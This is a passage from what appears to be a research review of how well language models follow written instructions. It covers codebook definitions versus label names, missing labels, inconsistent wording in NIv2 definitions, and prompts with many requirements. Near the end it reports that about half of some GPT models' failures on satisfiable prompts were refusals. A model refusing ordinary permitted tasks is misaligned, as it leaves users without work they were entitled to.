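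Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a better test than a drop in the score. They reassigned the definitions as in their experiment with demonstrations, but left the demonstrations out, and counted whether each answer followed the new definition, kept the original label, or did neither. These are the results in percent, leaving out invalid answers:

| Texts | Model | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
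| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US protest reports | Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 |
| US protest reports | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Party platforms | Mistral-7B | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Party platforms | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The protest codebook has eight labels. Picking one at random would match the new definition 12.5% of the time, so Mistral's 10.8% is no evidence that it followed the definitions. Llama followed them about twice as often as chance on protests and three times as often on violence, but it still kept the original label far more often. Its results come from only 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement. A drop in the score is also hard to interpret, because when the name and definition conflicted, models often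 chose a label that neither supported (the "neither" column).

Training on human-labeled examples didn't fix this. It improved the scores of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the normal codebooks, but when Mishra and colleagues repeated the test after training, both models kept the original labels more often than before on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 points. The rate at which they followed the new definitions changed by between −4 and +2 points. Each category had presumably kept the same name and meaning during training, so a model could learn the labels without using the codebook. *Codebook LLMs* reports that similar training raised Mistral's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82. A research team that saw only that improvement might well conclude that the model had learned to follow its codebook, and discover the mistake only after revising a definition.

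Models can use a label's definition when its name doesn't suggest a different meaning. He and colleagues replaced the names of their 15 political event categories with placeholders such as LABEL_1, so only the definitions showed what the categories meant. With short definitions, four small open models averaged a weighted F1 of 0.57, not far below their accuracy of 0.61 with the real names, though the two measures differ slightly. When He and colleagues instead gave each definition the name of another category, the F1 fell to 0.11. Adding examples and rules for difficult cases to the codebook didn't help with either the placeholders or the swapped names.

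The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of names, because the prompts with swapped names contradicted themselves. The instruction and some of the definitions still mentioned the original names, and the output examples were also unchanged.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied a more realistic conflict. Their datasets all label toxic or hateful messages but use different definitions. One requires an attack on a group's identity, while another covers any disruptive behavior in an online game. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41.

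The correlation between the quality of a model's explanations and how well it classified remained positive even when the prompt included the correct definition. It should have disappeared if the written definition had simply replaced the model's own idea. But a more capable model might both write better explanations and classify better, which would produce some correlation without either causing the other.

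Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the task's name. Still, when Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from a different dataset, the models' answers shifted systematically. Their reported confidence did not fall, so a user who had pasted in the wrong definition could not rely on it to reveal the mistake.

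A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the codebook may not specify the relevant distinction, or the reference label may be doubtful. *Codebook LLMs* checked samples by hand and found that between 4% and 10% of cases had an incorrect reference label. But it also found clear failures to follow the codebook. For example, Mistral put a statement about education funding under support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

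*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that using a more accurate model reduces random variation in the labels but not the bias that comes from the codebook. If the codebook doesn't say whether a rally in support of a politician counts as a protest, even a better model has little besides the word "protest" to base its decision on.

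## Can models work out labels the instruction leaves out?

Yin and colleagues shortened task definitions phrase by phrase and found that they could sometimes delete part of a list of labels without lowering the score. They concluded that models can infer the missing labels from the ones that remain.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from what they call a qualitative case study, in which they looked for patterns in shortened definitions, and they give one example. They don't report how many lists lost labels or, more importantly, whether the models still output the missing labels.

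### Why a deletion might do no harm

A label deleted from one part of a task definition may still appear in another. One NIv2 task is to classify a sentence about a religion as a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or unrelated. The definition lists all three labels and then explains each in its own sentence, so deleting "unrelated" from the list would leave the word in the explanation.

A demonstration may also show a label that the instruction leaves out. Every prompt included two demonstrations, which could show both labels in a two-label task but would miss at least three in a five-label task.

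The model may know the label set from training. Removing the label list from the instruction did no harm when a training task had used the same labels, so a model that has often answered Yes or No doesn't need to work out from Yes that the other label is No.

In other cases the missing label is easy to infer because the remaining labels form a scale or a pair of opposites. One NIv2 definition gives the scale for rating a place as "1 star" to "5 stars". Its writer left out two, three and four stars, evidently expecting the reader to supply them. The reader can work out the number of labels, their order and their wording from the two ends of the scale.

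Suppose a magazine sorts its articles into chess, cooking, taxes and sailing, but the definition omits sailing. The other three topics don't suggest it. A model given an article about a yacht race may notice that no listed topic fits, but it still has to choose between "sailing", "boating" and "water sports", and exact match accepts only "sailing".

*Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) compares the true names of 15 action categories with names chosen from candidates that GPT-4o wrote. Only three match word for word. Others are close, such as "mopping the floor" for "cleaning the floor", and some are wrong, such as "climbing" for "cutting vegetables".

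### How little a rare label costs

A model may also lose a label completely without much effect on its score. If a label covers a share p of the cases, then:

overall accuracy = p × accuracy on that label + (1 − p) × accuracy on the rest

If a model is right 80% of the time on every label and stops using one that covers 5% of cases, its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If it had been right on only 20% of those cases, its accuracy would fall from 77% to 76%. Rouge-L can make the drop even smaller, since "4 stars" scores 50 out of 100 when the answer is "3 stars".

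This explanation is incomplete, because the search restored any phrase whose deletion lowered the score on its 100 examples. Even a small loss should therefore have kept the label in the instruction, unless a gain elsewhere offset it, which could easily happen. Suppose five of the examples have the rare label, and the model gets two of them right but also wrongly gives the label to three examples that don't have it. Deleting the label would lose two correct answers and might gain three.

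The label might also be absent from the sample. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a label that covers 1% of cases, but less than a 1% chance of missing one that covers 5%. Yin and colleagues balanced their samples for the official test tasks. If they did the same for the search, few labels would have been rare, and this explanation would be much weaker.

Scoring each label separately would reveal the problem. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) did this for models that sorted reports of attacks by type without being given any examples. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 on bombings but 0.07 on the category "Unknown", a failure that didn't show in its overall accuracy.

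### What demonstrations tell a model about the labels

Demonstrations can show a model the set of possible labels even when their answers are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, from 774 million parameters to the full-size GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points.

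When the models predicted a label from the input in the usual way, they scored 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the real set. Inputs and labels were paired arbitrarily in both cases, so the difference must come from seeing the real labels.

The result is weaker evidence about the pairing of inputs with labels than it first seemed. One of the models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every demonstration had a wrong label, and *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) later found that models do learn from the pairings. Neither finding undermines the conclusion that demonstrations convey which labels exist.

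Min and colleagues didn't test whether models can supply labels they haven't seen. When 16 labels are drawn at random from five options, any particular label has only a 3% chance of being left out. The scorer also picked the most probable answer from a fixed set, so a model couldn't invent a label, and it could choose a real one that it wouldn't have generated on its own.

A model may be able to infer other labels from a single one. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that performance was much higher with one demonstration than with none, apparently because one was enough for the model to recognize the task. A model given "positive" after a film review can probably infer that "negative" is also allowed.

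Demonstrations can also steer a model away from a correct label that they don't include. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. These heads focus on the labels in the demonstrations and make the model more likely to output them, even when all of them are wrong. Cho and colleagues reduced this bias by training models to pay less attention to incorrect labels.

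### When the correct label is missing

More direct evidence comes from experiments that delete the correct answer from the options. The model can then restore it, force a wrong choice, or abstain. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tried this with questions about children's stories, which have four options each, and with messages to a bank, which models had to sort into 77 intents. These are the scores in percent:

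| Prompt | Stories: people | Stories: GPT-4o | Stories: Claude 3 Opus | Bank: GPT-4o | Bank: Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer listed | 100 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| Deleted; "none-of-them" is an option | 96 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Deleted; instruction allows "none-of-them" | 97 | 80.4 | 62.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Deleted; no hint | 93 | 41.3 | 60.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

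In the last row, a reply counted as right if it rejected all the options or gave a correct answer that wasn't listed. In the two rows above it, only "none-of-them" counted, so a model that supplied the missing answer got no credit. The smaller open models often did this, so their scores with hints understate how often they noticed that the correct answer was missing.

The two tasks differ in a similar way to the star ratings and the magazine topics. A model can usually find the missing answer to a story question in the story, whereas the name of a missing intent depends on how one bank divides up its customers' problems. But the banking task was also harder to begin with, and some of the 76 remaining intents were probably close enough to look acceptable. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that models were better at noticing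 that no listed intent fits when the list was shorter.

The way a model adds a missing answer also affects scoring. If the options were "A. Bob, B. James, C. Stephanie" and the correct answer was Rick, GPT-4o would add "D. Rick", while Claude 3 tended to write "C. Rick". A script that read only the letter would record Claude's reply as Stephanie and mark it wrong. People wrote "Rick" or pointed out that something was wrong with the question.

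Models may recall some of the missing labels from training rather than work them out. The bank's intent names contain underscores, as in "lost_or_stolen_card". When the researchers changed these to hyphens, Llama 3 was the only one of five models that still produced underscores, so it had probably seen the dataset in training. It scored 8.5% on the bank messages without a hint, more than either model in the table. Mistral scored 9.3% without producing underscores, but this doesn't rule out that it had seen the dataset too, since it could have copied the new hyphens.

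*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can work out a label that nothing implies. It describes a model that was trained to sort benchmark questions by subject and then given 102 questions about an invented subject, magic. The model's accuracy was zero without a description of the new category and 94% with one in the prompt. The model had learned a fixed set of categories, so a general chatbot might do better without a description.

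### Newer models and missing answers

Recent models are much better at rejecting a bad set of options, at least when warned in the prompt. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from mathematics questions. They told models to abstain if no option was valid and warned them that a wrong choice would lose a point. To rule out cases where a model didn't know the answer, they also looked separately at the questions it had solved in every earlier run. On those questions, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19%.

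Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference, but warning the model that there might be no valid option helped. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it could solve when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 9% when the prompt also included the warning. Mathematics is a favorable case because a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. On questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 42% of the time, even with the warning.

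Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found larger differences between models. They combined the options for five questions about the same passage into one list, deleted two of the correct answers, and told models they could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of the unanswerable questions anyway, and Qwen3-32B answered 99%. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, with "none of these" printed among the options, the rates were 10% and 52%. But in that format, ten of the eleven models also rejected more questions that did have an answer. All eleven ran with little or no reasoning, so they might have done better in normal use.

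Neither of these experiments gave credit for adding a label, so they can't show whether the models could have restored the right one. Tests of this kind may also leave out the labels that are easiest to restore. For example, when *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) adds "none of the above" to questions, it excludes those whose options form a natural progression.

Models can propose new categories when developers ask for them. In *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a model suggests labels for papers that don't fit the known categories. Software then merges similar suggestions and drops those with few papers, and the model sorts the papers into the categories that remain. This is useful, but the system is told that labels are missing and can choose their names.

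### Training models not to fill the gap

Some developers treat it as a mistake when a model adds a label. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) trained models to mark items in a text, such as people or diseases, according to written guidelines. During training they randomly deleted some labels from both the prompt and the correct output. If "person" was missing from the guidelines, the model had to leave people unmarked, even though it had marked them in other examples. Without this step, the average F1 on new datasets fell from 55.3 to 54.0. The gain is small, but it suggests that using only the listed labels helps when the list is complete.

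*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses a similar method for classification. Its training data includes messages whose true intent is not among the candidates, with "out of scope" as the correct answer. A model trained either way should be worse at restoring a label the writer forgot, but better at respecting a deliberate omission.

### An experiment that could settle it

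No one seems to have tested the partial-label claim directly. An experiment would have to delete one label at a time and measure how often the model still gets that label's cases right:

share retained = accuracy on the label's cases with the label deleted ÷ accuracy on the same cases with the full list

It would also have to remove the other sources of the label one by one:

| Possible source of the missing label | How to remove it |
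| --- | --- |
| Another part of the definition | Delete every mention of the label |
| A demonstration | Use none, or only ones with other labels |
| Training | Use label words that the model hasn't seen |
| A scale or pair of opposites | Use unrelated labels |

Invented labels would help show whether a model inferred a missing label or remembered it from training. A model is unlikely to have seen a scale from "1 zub" to "5 zubs", but it could still easily work out "3 zubs". If the labels are unrelated nonsense words, a model can't infer a missing one, so if it outputs that label, it must have found it elsewhere in the prompt.

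The test set needs many cases of each deleted label. A balanced sample of 100 cases with five labels has 20 per label, so an accuracy of 50% on one label would have a standard error of 11 points. With 200 cases per label, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

A person should also read the answers, or at least those that aren't on the list. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection with 16 categories, counts any reply that doesn't name one of those categories as an error. A rule like that would score a sensible synonym for a deleted label the same as nonsense.

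Finally, the prompt should come in two versions, one that tells the model to choose only from the list and one that doesn't say whether the list is complete. Answering "3 stars" breaks the instruction in the first version but may be what the writer wanted in the second.

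## Does inconsistent wording by many authors cause the gap?

Yin and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may lie in the definitions rather than the models. Many people wrote the definitions, each in their own way, and this inconsistency may make the key information hard for a model to find. They ran an experiment on this idea, but it changed other things besides consistency.

### How 88 people wrote the definitions

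NIv2's contributors were practitioners who answered a public call and students who took part as a class project. They took tasks from public datasets or from intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, or invented simple ones such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. If a dataset already had instructions for its annotators, Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse them, so some of the wording is older than NIv2. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), which introduced a smaller predecessor of NIv2, notes that that dataset's instructions are elaborate because various researchers wrote them for crowdworkers.

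One or two other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds. They checked that the instruction was clear, concise and sufficient for an average speaker to do the task. Three crowdworkers then commented on each English task, and one of the authors revised the definition. Nobody seems to have checked whether it resembled the definitions of other tasks. The predecessor had separate fields for things to avoid and points to emphasize, but Wang and colleagues merged these into the definition to make collection easier. A warning can now appear anywhere in the definition.

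Two tasks that both ask for a question show how much the results vary:

| | Task 1580 | Task 405 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A statement | A summary of a story |
| Length | One sentence, 15 words | Eight sentences, 87 words |
| Verb | "generate" | "create", later "ask" |
| Order | Input and action together | Input, action, suggestions, a requirement, a detail of the input, more requirements |
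| Demands on the question | The statement must contain the answer | The story must contain the answer; be specific; use full names, not pronouns; leave out actors' names; cover the whole plot |

The choice between "generate" and "create" is arbitrary, and using the same verb everywhere wouldn't affect a model. But the warning about actors' names is needed because some of the summaries contain them, and task 1580 doesn't need it. So some of the variation between definitions gives a model information about the tasks.

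### Triplets and meta-tuning

Yin and colleagues rewrote every definition as a triplet with the headings "Task input", "Task action" and "Task output". They used a parser to extract a noun phrase for the input and a verb phrase for the action. The output entry contained the labels and their definitions for classification tasks, and only the name of the output, such as "a question", for generation tasks. They then checked all the triplets by hand.

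Without the headings, the triplet for task 405 has 17 words and the one for task 1580 has 16. The two definitions now look almost alike only because task 405 has lost its suggestions and most of its requirements.

Yin and colleagues also added a stage before instruction tuning, called meta-tuning, to accustom the model to the style of the definitions:

1. Give the model one of the three headings and the task's two demonstrations.
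2. Train it to write the entry that belongs under that heading.
3. Do this for all three headings and all the training tasks.
4. Start ordinary instruction tuning from the resulting model.

These are the Rouge-L scores on the 119 test tasks, where the test definitions were in the same form as the training definitions:

| Model | Full definition | Triplet | Triplet and meta-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
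| BART-Large | 40.70 | 43.76 | 44.89 |
| T5-Large | 47.50 | 50.84 | 51.46 |
| T5-XL | 54.08 | 55.58 | 56.12 |

The standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.4, so the gains from triplets are almost certainly real. BART-Large's gain is more impressive than it looks because a baseline that picks random labels and copies inputs already scores 38.61 on these tasks. Triplets raised the model's lead over that baseline from 2 points to 5.

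Meta-tuning added another 0.5 to 1.1 points, a gain that is harder to interpret. Meta-tuning may have accustomed the models to the style, but it also gave them practice in working out a task from two demonstrations, which would help with any style. Yin and colleagues also searched for new training settings after meta-tuning, which could explain part of a gain as small as half a point.

### What else the triplets changed

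Triplets make the definitions more uniform, but they also make most of them shorter and put the output under its own heading. Any of these changes could have raised the scores.

Shortening alone can have an effect of this size. T5-Large gained 2.5 points on the development tasks when Yin and colleagues just deleted the input descriptions, which doesn't make the remaining sentences more alike. (The two gains come from different sets of tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other.) All three models also improved when the compression algorithm cut their definitions to ungrammatical fragments, which have little consistency in style.

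Uniformity alone doesn't seem to be enough either. The metadata form was at least as uniform as the triplets, but both T5 models scored slightly lower with it than with full definitions on the development tasks. However, the metadata form also left out most of the definitions' content, and that loss could have offset a benefit from uniformity.

The best evidence that triplets do more than shorten definitions comes from T5-XL. Deleting input descriptions lowered its score by 2 points on the development tasks, while triplets raised it by 1.5 on the test tasks. The triplets apparently helped, but the reason may have been their headings rather than their consistency. Definitions by 88 authors could all have a heading for the output and still differ in everything else.

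T5-XL also gained only about half as much as each of the two smaller models. Yin and colleagues suggest larger models may be better at finding the key information in unstructured text. If that's right, inconsistent wording should matter little for models hundreds of times larger, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

A more basic problem with the test is that the triplets delete much of the key information that models were neglecting. The hypothesis is that inconsistent wording keeps models from using all the key information, but a higher score with triplets doesn't show that a model uses more of it. For example, the triplet for task 405 leaves out the warning about actors' names. If a model then writes a question that names an actor, it does what the original writer warned against, but its Rouge-L score may hardly change.

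### The missing control

The experiment compares two of four possible versions of the definitions:

| | Authors' own wording | Uniform wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All content | Tested (full definitions) | Not tested |
| Key content only | Not tested | Tested (triplets) |

The missing control is in the top right. Someone would have to rewrite every definition in the same order, with the same headings and the same verbs, but keep every warning and detail:

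effect of consistency = score with uniform wording and all content − score with original wording and all content

A second check, the bottom left, would restate each triplet in many different styles without changing its content or length. If inconsistent wording causes the gap, scores should fall back toward those of the full definitions. Either experiment should also test whether the model obeys details such as the ban on actors' names, since the hypothesis is about the model's use of the definition as well as its score.

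The closest published experiment is by Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*. They studied differences between whole collections, which can be extreme: a summarization task may have a full paragraph of instructions in NIv2 and only the keyword "Summarize:" in another collection. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite instructions from other collections in the format of NIv2, and compared this with a simple rule that moved existing text into NIv2's fields. The model was a T5 with 3 billion parameters. These are average Rouge-L scores for prompts with a definition and correct demonstrations:

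| Experiment | Original formats | Converted by rule | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on NIv2, test on other collections | 10.8 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Train on NIv2 plus another collection, test on NIv2 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 56.9 |

The first row is weaker evidence for consistency than it looks, because the simple rule achieved nearly all of the gain and rewriting the instructions added only 2 points. For one collection, Flan, that rule could leave the definition blank and add demonstrations from the training data. The demonstrations and the familiar layout may therefore explain most of the improvement.

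The second row is more relevant to NIv2 because the inconsistency is in the training data. Removing the inconsistency raised the score by only 0.4 points. Liang and colleagues say their method did slightly better than the rule here, but its average was slightly lower.

They found larger gains, of 1.3 to 2.4 points, when they trained on only 20 NIv2 tasks plus 20 or 40 from another collection. At least half the training tasks were then in a different format from the test, so converting them gave the model far more examples in the test format. NIv2 on its own has no such mismatch, since the same community wrote its training and test definitions.

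This isn't the missing control either, because GPT-3.5 didn't always keep the content the same. Liang and colleagues warn that its versions could invent restrictions or change the task in critical ways. But the differences between collections lowered the model's score by only about half a point in the full-scale experiment. The differences between NIv2's authors are much smaller, so they are unlikely to explain most of T5-XL's gain from triplets.

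### Does varied wording do harm in training?

Every task added to NIv2 brings its own wording, yet models trained on more tasks perform better. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757. The benefit of the extra tasks may have hidden harm from inconsistent wording, so a better test is to vary the wording while keeping the tasks the same.

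Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, tested varied wording on 426 tasks from the collection. Graduate students wrote several alternative definitions for each task, and small models trained on either the original definition alone or the original plus the alternatives. The models that also trained on the alternatives did 17% better on average when they trained and tested on a single task, and about 10% better on tasks they hadn't trained on.

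The comparison probably favored varied wording, because pairing each example with several definitions produces more training prompts. When Puri and colleagues used fewer examples to compensate, they described the result only as competitive. It's safer to conclude that varied wording did no harm than that it helped.

Another of their results fits the inconsistency hypothesis better. They trained a small T5 on all the data for a single task, then removed the definition at test time. The score fell from 79.4 to 73.5 for the model trained with one wording of the definition, but only from 83.2 to 83.0 for the model trained with several. Puri and colleagues count this as robustness, but the second model evidently didn't need the definition, and the varied wording may have taught it to rely on something else. A model trained on only one task hardly needs a definition anyway, so the result may not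 carry over to training on hundreds of tasks.

### Rewriting instructions for GPT-3

Instructions can also be hard for a model to use because their authors wrote them for people. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, rewrote crowdsourcing instructions for 12 tasks using five techniques:

| Technique | Change to the instruction |
| --- | --- |
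| Pattern | Replace abstract descriptions with typical wording of the output |
| Itemizing | Turn paragraphs into lists and "don't" into "do" |
| Decomposition | Split the task into simpler ones |
| Restraining | Add a statement of what the output may be |
| Specialization | Drop generic text and describe the specific operation |

The rewriting raised the Rouge-L score of an instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 44 to 58 with five examples in the prompt, and from 33 to 50 without examples. These gains are much larger than those from triplets, and they didn't depend on making the instructions uniform, since Mishra and colleagues chose changes to suit each task. They also didn't train GPT-3 on the original instructions, so inconsistency among those instructions can't have harmed its training.

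Shortening doesn't explain the gains well either, because the tasks whose instructions shrank the most didn't always improve the most. But the rewriting was partly fitted to the model, since one author tested changes on GPT-3 with a few development examples, spending about 15 minutes per task on each technique. Just choosing the best of 12 existing layouts for the original instructions raised the score with five examples from 44 to 47, so trial and error probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

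A rewritten prompt can also raise the score without making the task clearer. In one case, the original instruction was to write questions that require common sense and are "easy for humans and hard for AI machines". The new instruction to GPT-3 was to use phrases such as "what may happen" and "why might". A person would learn more about the purpose of the task from the original, but the phrases in the new version are likely to match the reference questions.

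Crowdworkers tend to copy the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets, which supplied 10 of the 12 reframing tasks. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the data crowdworkers wrote. For questions about the duration of events, all the examples in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. In two datasets where Parmar and colleagues could compare, the pattern was much rarer when the instructions had no examples.

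Suppose the reference question is "How long did the meeting last?" and a model writes "How long did he sleep?" The two questions share their first three words, so the answer gets a Rouge-L of 55 even if nobody in the passage slept. A model could learn this opening from two demonstrations without reading the definition. Too much consistency within a dataset may therefore also contribute to the gap, because it makes the definition less necessary.

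### Unfamiliar wording

Models trained on NIv2 cope well with at least one kind of variation. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, altered the definitions of the test tasks after training. Averaging their results for the six types of English task scored by exact match gives these percentages:

| Definition | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
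| Original | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| Sentences in random order | 38.2 | 51.7 |
| 5 to 10 words deleted | 34.4 | 51.5 |
| Words in random order | 12.2 | 49.1 |

Sentence order barely mattered, so the different orders that contributors chose probably did little harm. Demonstrations offset most of the damage from the other changes. With two demonstrations and the definition of a different, randomly chosen task, the model still averaged 40.1, about the same as with the correct definition alone.

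Models can be less accurate when instructions are phrased differently from those in their training data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language research and compared them with instructions from the models' training data, without giving any demonstrations. Five models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points of accuracy on average with the new instructions. The losses were mostly small on MMLU, but on one group of classification tasks the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%.

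Across seven datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. The wrong instruction required the same form of answer as the correct one, so the model could presumably infer the task from the input, as T0++ did with some of Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates.

These results suggest that matching the test wording to the training wording matters more than consistency itself. Yin and colleagues trained and tested their models on definitions written as triplets, so the wording matched. A user who wrote an ordinary paragraph for a model trained only on triplets might get worse results than before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their method, which assumes that the user knows the right format.

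Sun and colleagues instead trained a small set of additional parameters so that the model would make similar predictions for paraphrases of the same instruction. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca's accuracy with unfamiliar instructions from 42.9% to 46.6% on tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, and didn't lower it with familiar ones. Ordinary training on the same paraphrases slightly lowered accuracy with both kinds of instruction.

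Wording still matters for newer models. GPT-5 did clearly worse on IFEval when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt, although some versions changed a requirement as well as its phrasing. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 followed only some phrasings of a reversed instruction. Neither result shows that inconsistent training instructions are the cause. Current models have presumably learned from instructions in far more styles than NIv2 contains, yet the largest Qwen3.5 followed nearly all the reversed instructions on sentiment and multiple-choice questions. Inconsistent wording may make instructions harder to learn from, but it evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to follow them.

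## Which requirements get dropped when an instruction contains many?

Even a clear, consistently worded instruction can contain many requirements. A request for a report might set its length, structure, tone and file name, and a report that gets only the length wrong still doesn't meet the request.

### Why a high score per requirement can mislead

Suppose a model meets each requirement with probability p, and its success on one has no bearing on the others. Then:

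chance of meeting all n requirements = pⁿ

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 | All 10 | All 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten requirements about 60% of the time and all twenty about 36% of the time. A score that averages over requirements hides this difference because it is 95% in both cases. Partial credit under Rouge-L can hide it too. To meet all twenty 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

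Failures on different requirements may not be independent. A model that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time would meet all ten in 95% of responses if its failures always happened together, but in only 50% if it never failed more than one at once. A benchmark therefore needs to report both the average per requirement and the share of responses that meet every requirement.

Early models often violated even a single explicit ban. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2 instructions for writing questions about news stories. The instructions banned "why" and "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs analyzed contained one.

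### From one requirement to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measures the decline across 15 models and 36 types of requirement. Each prompt names a topic and adds 1 to 12 requirements in random order. One example, which most people would also find hard, is a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter e, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A script checks every requirement, and another rules out combinations that no text could satisfy.

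The study fits one curve to the average pass rate per requirement and another to the share of responses that meet every requirement. These are the values of the two curves, in percent:

| Requirements in the prompt | Average pass rate per requirement | Responses that meet all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 69 |
| 2 | 66 | 47 |
| 4 | 56 | 23 |
| 8 | 41 | 5 |
| 12 | 29 | 1 |

(The first row should show the same number twice, but the two curves fit the data slightly differently.)

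In the curve fitted to the last column, each added requirement removes about 31% of the remaining chance of a perfect response, so the largest drops in percentage points come at the start. The study calls this drop a phase transition, but the curve has no threshold where performance suddenly collapses. The share of perfect responses first fell below half at seven requirements for GPT-5.5 (the strongest model), six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve models. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

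The study tested whether failures are independent by computing a correlation for 601 pairs of requirements, where 0 means the two failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The average was 0.07. The few high values, around 0.5, belonged to pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences usually also fails to spell out the required word with the first letters of its sentences.

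One can't check this by multiplying the averages. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of actual responses met all eight requirements. Most of the gap probably arises because the average mixes very different models and requirements. If one model met each requirement 80% of the time and another 2% of the time, their average would be 41%, but the first would meet all eight 17% of the time.

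The study concludes that failures accumulate and that requirements don't interfere with one another. The first claim is convincing, but the average pass rate for a single requirement also falls from 72% to 41% as others are added, even though the longer lists don't contain harder types of requirement. Something about a longer list makes each requirement less likely to be met, even if no particular pair conflicts.

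Some of that decline has little to do with losing track of requirements. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible prompts were refusals. Other models used up their output limit on reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A refusal or a truncated response can fail many requirements at once, so these failures aren't independent. The study's correlations hardly reflect this, because they are medians across models and only some models had these problems.

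### The requirements that fail first

Some requirements survive in a long list much better than others. These are pass rates, in percent, for a selection from the study:

| Requirement | On its own | Average over all list lengths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Include a bullet list | 99 | 67 |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
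| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 87 | 38 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |

Models can evidently write three paragraphs, since they always do so when that is the only requirement. But with each added requirement, structural requirements such as this one lost twice as much of their original pass rate as requirements about particular words did.

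The study argues that some requirements are fragile because they need tracking throughout the response, while the sturdy ones need a single decision. As evidence, it compares each requirement's pass rate with a score that gives partial credit. Pass rates tended to fall faster for requirements with many near misses, such as a 48-word text when the target is 50.

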